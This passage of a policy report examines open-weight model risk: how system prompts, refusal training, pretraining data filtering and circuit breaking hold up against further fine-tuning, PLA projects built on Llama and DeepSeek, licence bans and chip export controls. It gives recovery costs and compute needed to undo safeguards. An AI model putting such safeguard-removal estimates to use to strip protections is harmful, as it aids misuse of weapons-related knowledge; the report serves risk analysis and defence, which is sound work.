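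The safety of Foundation-Sec's reasoning version depends heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. Cisco's Yang and colleagues gave several models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Foundation-Sec's reasoning version handled 93% safely with a system prompt but only 54.25% without one, while Llama 3.1 8B handled 62.75% safely. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out, so the lower Foundation-Sec figure is the relevant one for deliberate misuse.

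WhiteRabbitNeo is a family of Llama 3.1 models that its developers tuned for offensive security and left uncensored. In Cisco's tests, the 8-billion-parameter version scored within a point of the original Llama on all four security benchmarks. It may answer requests that Llama would refuse, but the tests showed no sign that the tuning had added security knowledge.

Developers withheld data more often than models. Cisco published Foundation-Sec's weights but described its corpus as proprietary and kept two of its ten benchmarks private. Trend Micro released both its models and its datasets. Shanghai AI Laboratory published Intern-S1's weights. Google kept SecGemini in a closed preview, at least until April 2025.

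Kassianik and colleagues defended their release by arguing that serious attackers already have the compute and data to train their own models, while defenders lack good tools. They offered no evidence about what attackers have, but their own training run supports the point about compute. If a week on one H100 is enough for such a run, withholding the finished weights would mainly hinder people who lack the training text rather than the compute.

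## Whether filtered pretraining data holds up against further training

Cisco's security model showed that a few billion specialist tokens can teach a released model narrow knowledge at little expense. Filtering pretraining data is meant to make that harder for hazardous subjects. The developer removes text on the subject before pretraining, so the model never learns it and a later actor has to teach it from scratch.

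Most developers rely on refusal training instead of filtering pretraining data. Refusal training is a part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, and a little further training can bring it out again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to make models tamper-resistant were consistently undone within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights on a batch of text). Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose an ability, has proved similarly fragile.

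### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from random weights. Each received 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. One model read everything, and the others read a filtered version of the same text. The researchers tested "biothreat proxy knowledge", biology that is related to weapons research but that specialists consider fairly harmless to publish. The filter worked in stages:

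1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject.
2. A simple text search passed every document that contained fewer than two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it scored as being about the subject.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the text for the final training phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of that text. The classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

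On WMDP-Bio, the standard test of the missing knowledge, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options side by side and has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. They showed no overall loss on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or the parts of the MMLU exam outside biology.

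The researchers then trained the models further on scientific text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

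The filtered models could still use information supplied to them, and did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help.

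### How small the test was

Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or 0.05% of the compute used in the original pretraining. The table compares this with other runs on released weights, using the speed that Meta's Llama Team reported for its H100 chips.

| Further training | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
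| Longest test in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Half a minute |
| Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 10 minutes |
| EstLLM, on Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | An hour and a half |
| Swallow 70B | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | A little over a day |

A state laboratory that could repeat the Swallow run would have about 3,400 times the compute used in the longest test. With the same thousand chips, it could also pretrain an unfiltered model of this size from scratch in under a day. It could not pretrain a much larger model from scratch, and releases of those models are the most useful.

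O'Brien and colleagues say that their budget is not very large, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Their experiment is good evidence that filtering outlasts post-training safeguards and would stop someone with a small dataset and a rented chip. It doesn't show how much training would close the gap, because they report resistance only up to their limit, not the point at which the filtered models caught up.

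The test had other limitations. The models read only text and had no instruction tuning. They were also weaker than other open models of their size, because the researchers stopped training at 550 billion tokens, once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the public test. Like the security benchmarks, the tests covered only factual knowledge. A stronger attack than the ones the researchers tried could restore the knowledge sooner, so the results provide little evidence about the worst case.

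*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) disputes even the comparison with unfiltered models. It argues that changing how an unfiltered model's weights are expressed reproduces, with little effort, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured. Filtering ensures that the weights hold no information about the removed text, but it doesn't limit what the model can carry over from related subjects or how easily further training can change it. If the paper is right, some of the measured resistance may come from the weights being harder to train, not from missing knowledge.

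### Filtering single tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text and misses short passages on the filtered subject in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and tried to preserve biology, the subject most closely related to it. A classifier identified the medical tokens. In one version, the model could read these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

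Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders in place of filtered text, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with whole documents filtered out. Both gaps grew with model size because the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly as compute increased.

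The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and gave correct answers to consumer health questions 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model. They lost a little ability in biology and none in other subjects.

The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. If each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule, the largest took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would then be smaller than any in the series, so the estimate seems to depend on extrapolating the curve beyond the measured points.

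More importantly, the factor measures how badly a model learns medicine from text with the medicine removed, not how much medical text would restore the ability. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by training each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. Token filtering therefore took about nine times as many tokens to reverse as document filtering, although the first measure had put the two more than 200-fold apart.

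As models grow, the loss of efficiency rises, but the further training needed to reverse the filtering falls as a share of pretraining compute. Larger models are better learners in general, so they gain more from each page of the missing text. The filter may also miss some of that text, and Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently large models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that remain.

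### Recovery cost in protein models

Protein language models are well suited to measuring how much further training it takes to recover filtered capabilities, because they are small and their developers usually publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 315 billion tokens to predict hidden parts of proteins. The filtered models' training data excluded viral proteins, and the strictest filter also removed other proteins that resembled them.

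Filtering did more damage to larger models' predictions about viral proteins. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with filtering. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

They then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until their performance matched that of unfiltered models. The table gives the compute needed to reach that level at filling in hidden parts of one large group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP.

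| Parameters | Compute for full recovery | Tokens, by the 6ND rule |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 exaFLOP | Under 200 million |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP | 0.3 to 0.5 billion |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOP | 1.1 to 1.2 billion |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOP | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |

Recovery cost only 47 to 79 dollars in chip time, even for the largest model, and used less than half a percent of the compute spent on pretraining, which was about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 650 million parameters, the further training slightly raised loss on non-viral proteins, but the increase was less than a tenth of the gap that the training had closed.

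Maiwald and colleagues say that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grows with model size, which contradicts Rathi and Radford. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams set their training budgets. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so any fixed amount of recovery training was a smaller share. The protein models seem to need more recovery tokens as they grow, at least up to 650 million parameters, after which the intervals overlap. Maiwald and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger models' wider initial gap, which outweighed their faster learning.

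Maiwald and colleagues also treat the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* as enough to recover the lost ability, and they estimate the computing cost at under 100 dollars. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't claim this, since its filtered models were still resisting recovery after that much training. The figure is a fair estimate of what the test cost to run, but it isn't a measured cost of recovery.

The protein results may not carry over directly to general language models. A protein model needs example sequences, most of which are public, so the researchers left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimate. They trained one model per setting and used fewer steps than the architecture's original developers, which probably made the effect of filtering look smaller than it would after a full run.

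### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), at the Swiss university EPFL, used some of the documents that filtering would otherwise discard as examples of what the model should not learn. They again used medicine as the subject and first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on the most medical documents, which made the true next token less probable. This adds about 2% to pretraining compute.

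Researchers trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and counted how many tokens of medical research papers each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
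| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression took about twenty times as much further training to undo as document filtering, and this advantage had grown with each increase in size. General ability suffered little, though the model became somewhat worse at biology. The protection was still tiny in absolute terms. Processing 2.09 million tokens with a model of that size takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or half a minute on one H100, and further training overcame every method the researchers tested within their budget.

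These numbers look far worse for filtering than *Deep Ignorance* does, probably mostly because the two studies define recovery differently. Loss on medical papers can fall quickly because a model picks up their vocabulary and style. When Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models reached matching loss, they answered medical questions no better than before the further training. At 521 million parameters, the excess loss on the correct answers had risen slightly, from 1.37 to 1.54. *Deep Ignorance* used question answering to measure recovery from the start, so its models had to learn facts. Testing a dangerous ability directly is a better way to tell whether it has returned, and by that measure the loss figures understate how much training recovery takes.

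On medical questions, suppression stayed ahead of document filtering until the end of the longest run, but token filtering had caught up with suppression by then. The combination of token filtering and suppression is untested. Durability estimates also tend to fall with closer testing. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which better-tuned fine-tuning substantially lowered the durability first reported for models trained to resist tampering.

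### What limits an actor with plenty of compute

In all of these experiments, the researchers already had the missing text. An actor outside the laboratory first has to find it, judge whether it is accurate and know which parts matter. O'Brien and colleagues think this may become the main obstacle. They cite a cost of over 200,000 dollars for making the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless material, and expect hazardous collections to require rarer expertise. They also say nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to how much a model learns from it.

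How much filtering hinders a state programme depends much more on the expertise it already has than on how many chips it owns. A programme that employs the right specialists and holds their documents can teach a filtered model the subject or simply place the documents in its prompt. Computing power is a poor substitute for specialists and documents, because chips alone don't produce reliable text on a subject that few people know and fewer write about. The programmes that know the most also have the least need for the removed facts, and would want the model for its skill at reading, programming and planning.

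Filtering is meant to leave those general skills intact. Researchers judge a filter by how little it harms performance outside its target, and most of the filters covered here did well by that standard. The better a filter does, the more general ability anyone who downloads the weights has to build on.

The strict filter used for the *Deep Ignorance* models removed roughly 47 billion tokens, assuming the flagged documents were of average length. An actor that somehow had the same amount of suitable text and trained the model on all of it would use about a twelfth of the original pretraining compute. The true share could be higher, because flagged documents may be longer than average and training on the added text would cause some forgetting. Even so, this would take far less compute than training a model from scratch to have both the general abilities and knowledge of the missing field.

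The protection also depends on the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the work so far that filtering lasts best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well against toxic language or very narrow scientific topics, and one team found a filter ineffective on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter broad enough to weaken attacks would also have removed most of the knowledge Cisco wanted in its model.

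### Whether filtering denies the head start

Supporters of filtering can argue that it removes the head start a released model would otherwise give in the filtered field. The 1.8-billion-parameter model did no better there than an unfiltered model trained with a tiny fraction of the compute, so an actor would have to supply the knowledge itself, and most would-be misusers lack it. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could fairly efficiently teach a filtered model the missing material for trusted customers to use, but that an adversary would find this quite expensive.

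Maiwald and colleagues conclude from the recovery figures that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them, may also be necessary. Their results give some support to data controls. When they filtered out only some groups of viruses, such as those that infect humans, performance suffered mainly on the excluded families, which suggests that a model can't easily infer the missing sequences from the rest. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

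The evidence fits the second view better for an actor with both compute and data. Filtering shrinks its head start by the compute needed to teach one field, which was small wherever researchers measured it, and the actor still benefits from the rest of the compute used to train the original model. An actor without the data may get no head start in that field, whatever its budget. Both judgements rest on experiments with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects. Filtering also has this effect only if all strong open-weight models are filtered, since an actor can otherwise start from an unfiltered model of similar ability.

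## Military and security-service use of released models

Filtering pretraining data would least hinder actors such as state programmes with their own specialists and documents. Yet ChatBIT, the best-known military project built on released weights, probably involved less training than the longest recovery test on filtered models. ChatBIT is a chatbot for military questions that six Chinese researchers built from one of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama models and described in a June 2024 paper. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, brought it to wide attention on 1 November 2024.

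### How the researchers built ChatBIT

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. They considered existing language models too prone to inventing facts. Three of the six researchers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

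The researchers most likely used the first Llama as their base, though accounts differ. The Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang), names Llama 2 13B but dates its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 followed in July. OODA Loop's version of the story, under the same title, has "an earlier Llama 13B" instead. The Jamestown analysis, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024), also mentions Llama 2, but describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on 1 trillion tokens, which again fits the first Llama. The researchers' own abstract uses "LLaMA-13B", the spelling Meta used for the first version.

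The researchers trained ChatBIT on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. If a record averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass over the data would take about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five and a half hours on a single H100 at the speed Meta's Llama Team reported. Meta used about 10,000 times as much compute to pretrain the 13B model. Even if the records were ten times as long, they would total only 1 billion tokens, 1% of what the Swallow team used for Japanese. ChatBIT is therefore light fine-tuning, not continued pretraining. Cheung cites the paper in his account of low-rank fine-tuning, so the researchers may have left most of the weights unchanged.

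### What the comparison with GPT-4 meant

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, and that the researchers hadn't explained how they defined performance. Cheung traces the 90% to a different model, Vicuna-13B, which American university researchers had made by tuning Llama on chat conversations. Vicuna's developers had claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, which they used to judge the answers.

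Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT only with Vicuna-13B, on military questions. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model can score higher by matching the style of the references without knowing more. Cheung also describes two sample questions. ChatBIT correctly answered one about the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna did not, and gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of how much a weapon adds to combat power. These results are reasonable evidence that training on military dialogue helps a model answer military questions better than training on general chat does, but they don't show how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4.

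Nobody outside the project has shown that a military unit used ChatBIT. The researchers didn't say whether it had entered service, but wrote that they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters couldn't confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power, and neither the researchers nor China's defence ministry replied to questions. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any PLA use of the company's models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Pentagon spokesman John Supple said open models had both benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

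### Other projects built on Llama and its rivals

Cheung found similar work elsewhere in the Chinese defence industry. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, added evidence from patent applications by the PLA and its suppliers.

| Institution | Models named | Purpose | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) | Llama 2 | Choosing how to jam enemy radar | Simulation | Cheung |
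| Institute under Norinco, a state arms maker | Llama 2 70B | Controlling simulated forces in exercises | Research paper | Cheung |
| National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | Processing satellite data | Patent application | Haver |
| Academy of Military Science, information centre | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Patent application | Haver |
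| Another Norinco institute | ChatGLM | Intelligence analysis | Patent granted in 2025 | Haver |

The AVIC researchers used Llama 2 to set the general jamming parameters and smaller reinforcement-learning programs to react to an opponent's manoeuvres. This raised the reward score in one simulation by about 25 to 31%. The researchers chose the simulator and the reward, so the gain may not carry over to real radar. In a heading, Cheung describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the work he discusses consists of studies and simulations. One study looked at how police in Yueqing could use a model to summarise reports and sort incidents.

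The Norinco patent gives the most detail about method. It starts from ChatGLM, a family of Chinese open models from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. It proposes converting intelligence from agents, intercepted signals, imagery and public sources into instruction data, having military specialists check that data, and tuning the model on it with a method that changes few parameters. A separate database would hold the latest intelligence and add relevant items to the model's prompt, so operators wouldn't have to retrain the model after each new event.

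A shortage of data may explain why these projects stop at fine-tuning. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained in 2023 that the field lacked suitable text for training language models, partly because state secrets are hard to use for training. Continued pretraining on a new subject needs billions of tokens, and an institute that gathered that much secret material could hardly share the resulting model.

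Haver cautions that developers have reason to exaggerate and that inventors may name a model in a patent application without having used it. This seems possible for one application that lists a dozen models, including several closed ones. Published work also gives a skewed picture, because a laboratory that had successfully continued pretraining a large model on classified material would probably not publish the result. The absence of such a run from the public record is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

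### The turn to DeepSeek and Qwen

By 2025 the PLA was mainly requesting Chinese models. Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders filed that year and Alibaba's Qwen in one. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. That is a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day, although most of those presumably have nothing to do with AI. Private companies won most of the contracts.

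A tender shows only what a unit wants to buy, but in February 2025 Norinco showed a finished product, an autonomous support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters couldn't verify this, and speed doesn't show that the assessments were good. Police were also testing DeepSeek for analysing surveillance video and writing incident reports. The Jamestown Foundation says most of these projects were pilots and that police used the model mainly to draft documents.

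PLA specialists disagreed about DeepSeek's value. Researchers at an army academy judged its R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles and said its V3 model tended to assign targets too aggressively. They described V3 as the more compact model, but both have 671 billion parameters, which raises doubts about how closely the researchers had worked with the models. Other evaluators noted unstable response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

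McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on thousands of PLA procurement documents covering three years for *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek for a system to control groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for psychological attack and propaganda.

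A PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 came closer to model development. The laboratory wanted sixteen H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. Sixteen chips would be ample for fine-tuning. At the speed Meta's Llama Team reported, they could also train a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion more tokens, the size of the Swallow run, in about eleven weeks. Nothing in the request shows that the laboratory planned to do this. DeepSeek's best-known 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that it trained on answers from R1, so "DeepSeek-70B" was probably built on Meta's weights.

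In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published further notices. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models in October 2024 for an office network where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

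### Evidence from other countries

There is less evidence about other states' forces, partly because few of them publish as much of their research and procurement. In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported espionage malware that prompted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. The team attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the published model through Hugging Face's hosted service, without training it further.

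The United States has used released weights openly. In November 2024, three days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. On the same day Scale AI, an American data and AI company, introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on material including military doctrine and the international law of armed conflict. Scale offered it only inside controlled government systems, for tasks such as planning operations and assessing an adversary's weaknesses.

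Defense Llama and ChatBIT are both general models lightly trained on military material. Defense Llama started from a much stronger base, Llama 3, while ChatBIT used the first 13B Llama. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and the older model on 1 trillion. Llama 3 was as available to download in China as in the United States, so this advantage didn't come from privileged access.

### Whether open release gave the PLA anything

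Cheung told Reuters that ChatBIT was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, replied that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She was right that the researchers added very little, but this also counts against Meta, because the less they added, the more of ChatBIT's ability came from the weights they had downloaded.

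How much those weights helped them depends on what they would otherwise have used. Without any released model, they would have needed about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to match the 13B Llama. That would take a thousand H100s two or three days, or sixteen H100s about 20 weeks, not counting work on the data and failed attempts. If Llama alone had been unavailable, they could have started from ChatGLM, Qwen or Baichuan. The first Llama was over a year old by then and, as Chinese researchers themselves pointed out, weak in Chinese. The Norinco patent, filed four months after the ChatBIT paper, uses ChatGLM for much the same purpose.

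Replacements are even easier to find now. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the largest family of any model on the site. Withholding one American model would probably make little difference to the PLA for ordinary question answering, translation and document work. It would matter more if the model were clearly better than anything Chinese developers publish, and it would have mattered more in the early period, when Llama had few rivals. Some Chinese models are also built on Llama's weights, as "DeepSeek-70B" probably is.

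The PLA can get a Chinese company's weights even if the company doesn't publish them. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The House committees reported with moderate confidence that visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a PLA cyber unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit, though the committees didn't know what the visitors discussed. If these claims are correct, open release by Chinese developers matters less to the PLA than to other users.

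Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models. Reuters' *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, based on more than 80 papers and patents, describes how researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that they would have weights they could run entirely on military networks, because they considered outside services unsuitable for classified material.

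William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, doubted that anyone could keep China out of "the cookie jar" because American and Chinese AI researchers work together so closely. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China have since reported jointly on the reverse problem. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, and their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative.

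### What licence bans achieve

Meta's terms prohibit using its models for military purposes, warfare, nuclear industries and espionage. Cheung calls such clauses "paper tigers", and the record supports him for the PLA. Meta can't recall the weights and has no court where it could realistically sue the Academy of Military Science. Limiting the first Llama to approved researchers didn't help either, as copies were circulating online within about a week.

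Meta's ban on military use did bind organisations that American courts can reach. US defence contractors needed the company's permission, so Meta had to announce an exception for them. A military-use clause in an open licence therefore restrains the developer's own country and its allies first, though the developer can grant them exceptions. It may also deter Chinese companies with customers or assets abroad, although AVIC and Norinco were already under American restrictions and had little more to lose.

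Terms of service are easier to enforce for closed models because the provider controls access. Anthropic says it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and runs monitoring systems. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, still used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. The company can close an account when it notices such use, but the researchers would keep the data they had already collected and anything they had trained on it.

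## What released weights save under chip export controls

A model's licence terms don't stop a foreign military laboratory from using published weights, but the laboratory still needs chips to train them further. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chip exports through licensing. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea.

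In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on chip sales to China and now decides case by case on chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would refuse (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). It will probably still refuse sales linked to military, intelligence or surveillance programmes, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off-limits to China. Beijing also limits purchases, and Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200s only in special circumstances, such as for university research (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026).

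A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November extended the controls to rented computing power. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give a company from an embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres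 that already serve them have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

None of this applies to published weights. The November rule removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had never enforced that control, which exempted published weights.

### From tokens to chips and days

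Meta used 7.0 million H100-hours (one H100 working for one hour) to train Llama 3.1 70B on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to its model card. At the same rate, training it on another 100 billion tokens would take 1/150 as much compute, or about 47,000 H100-hours, which is about two days on 1,000 chips.

Counting operations gives a lower figure of about 29,000 H100-hours for the same run, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second. *Llama 3.1*, a page of notes on the model, lists between 380 and 430 trillion per chip for large runs, and NVIDIA gives the chip's theoretical peak as 989 trillion. The model card implies only about 250 trillion for the 70B model, perhaps because its hours include interruptions or work other than the main run. The card therefore gives the more cautious estimate of what an actor would need.

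The H200 has the same rated computing power as the H100 under the American rules, so a Chinese company with a licence for H200s loses little or nothing on this measure. Chinese chips are harder to convert into H100 equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as behind Nvidia's chips in absolute performance but gives no ratio. The table therefore uses two assumed round figures for a weaker chip, half and a fifth of an H100's useful work.

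| Training a 70-billion-parameter model | H100-hours | 1,000 H100s or H200s | 1,000 chips at half speed | 1,000 chips at a fifth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion more tokens | 47,000 | 2 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| 1 trillion more tokens | 467,000 | 19 days | 39 days | 97 days |
| Full pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | 7.0 million | 292 days | 19 months | 4 years |

With chips a fifth as fast as the H100, an actor could train a released model on another 100 billion tokens in under two weeks, but would need four years to repeat Meta's pretraining on the same hardware. Real clusters of weak chips may do worse than the table's estimates, because a large run also depends on memory and the connections between chips. If Huawei's disputed account of how it trained Pangu Pro MoE is right, domestic chips can sustain long runs.

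The November limit on rented computing power is well above what continued pretraining needs. Total processing performance is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million units is roughly 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens in less than three days, or on another trillion in 26. It could repeat the pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B in 13 months. Repeating the training of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.84 million H100-hours, would take nearly five years.

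The full 7 million H100-hours overstates what released weights save an actor with a narrow aim. The ATLAS formula, extrapolated far beyond its data, implies that training a dense 70-billion-parameter model from scratch for one language becomes the better choice at 2.1 trillion tokens of that language. At Meta's rate of compute per token, that is about 980,000 H100-hours, or six weeks on 1,000 chips. An actor with less compute than that is better off starting from released weights, even if it only cares about its own language. Export controls leave more actors below that threshold, which makes released weights more valuable to the groups the controls are meant to hold back.

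### What the weights don't save

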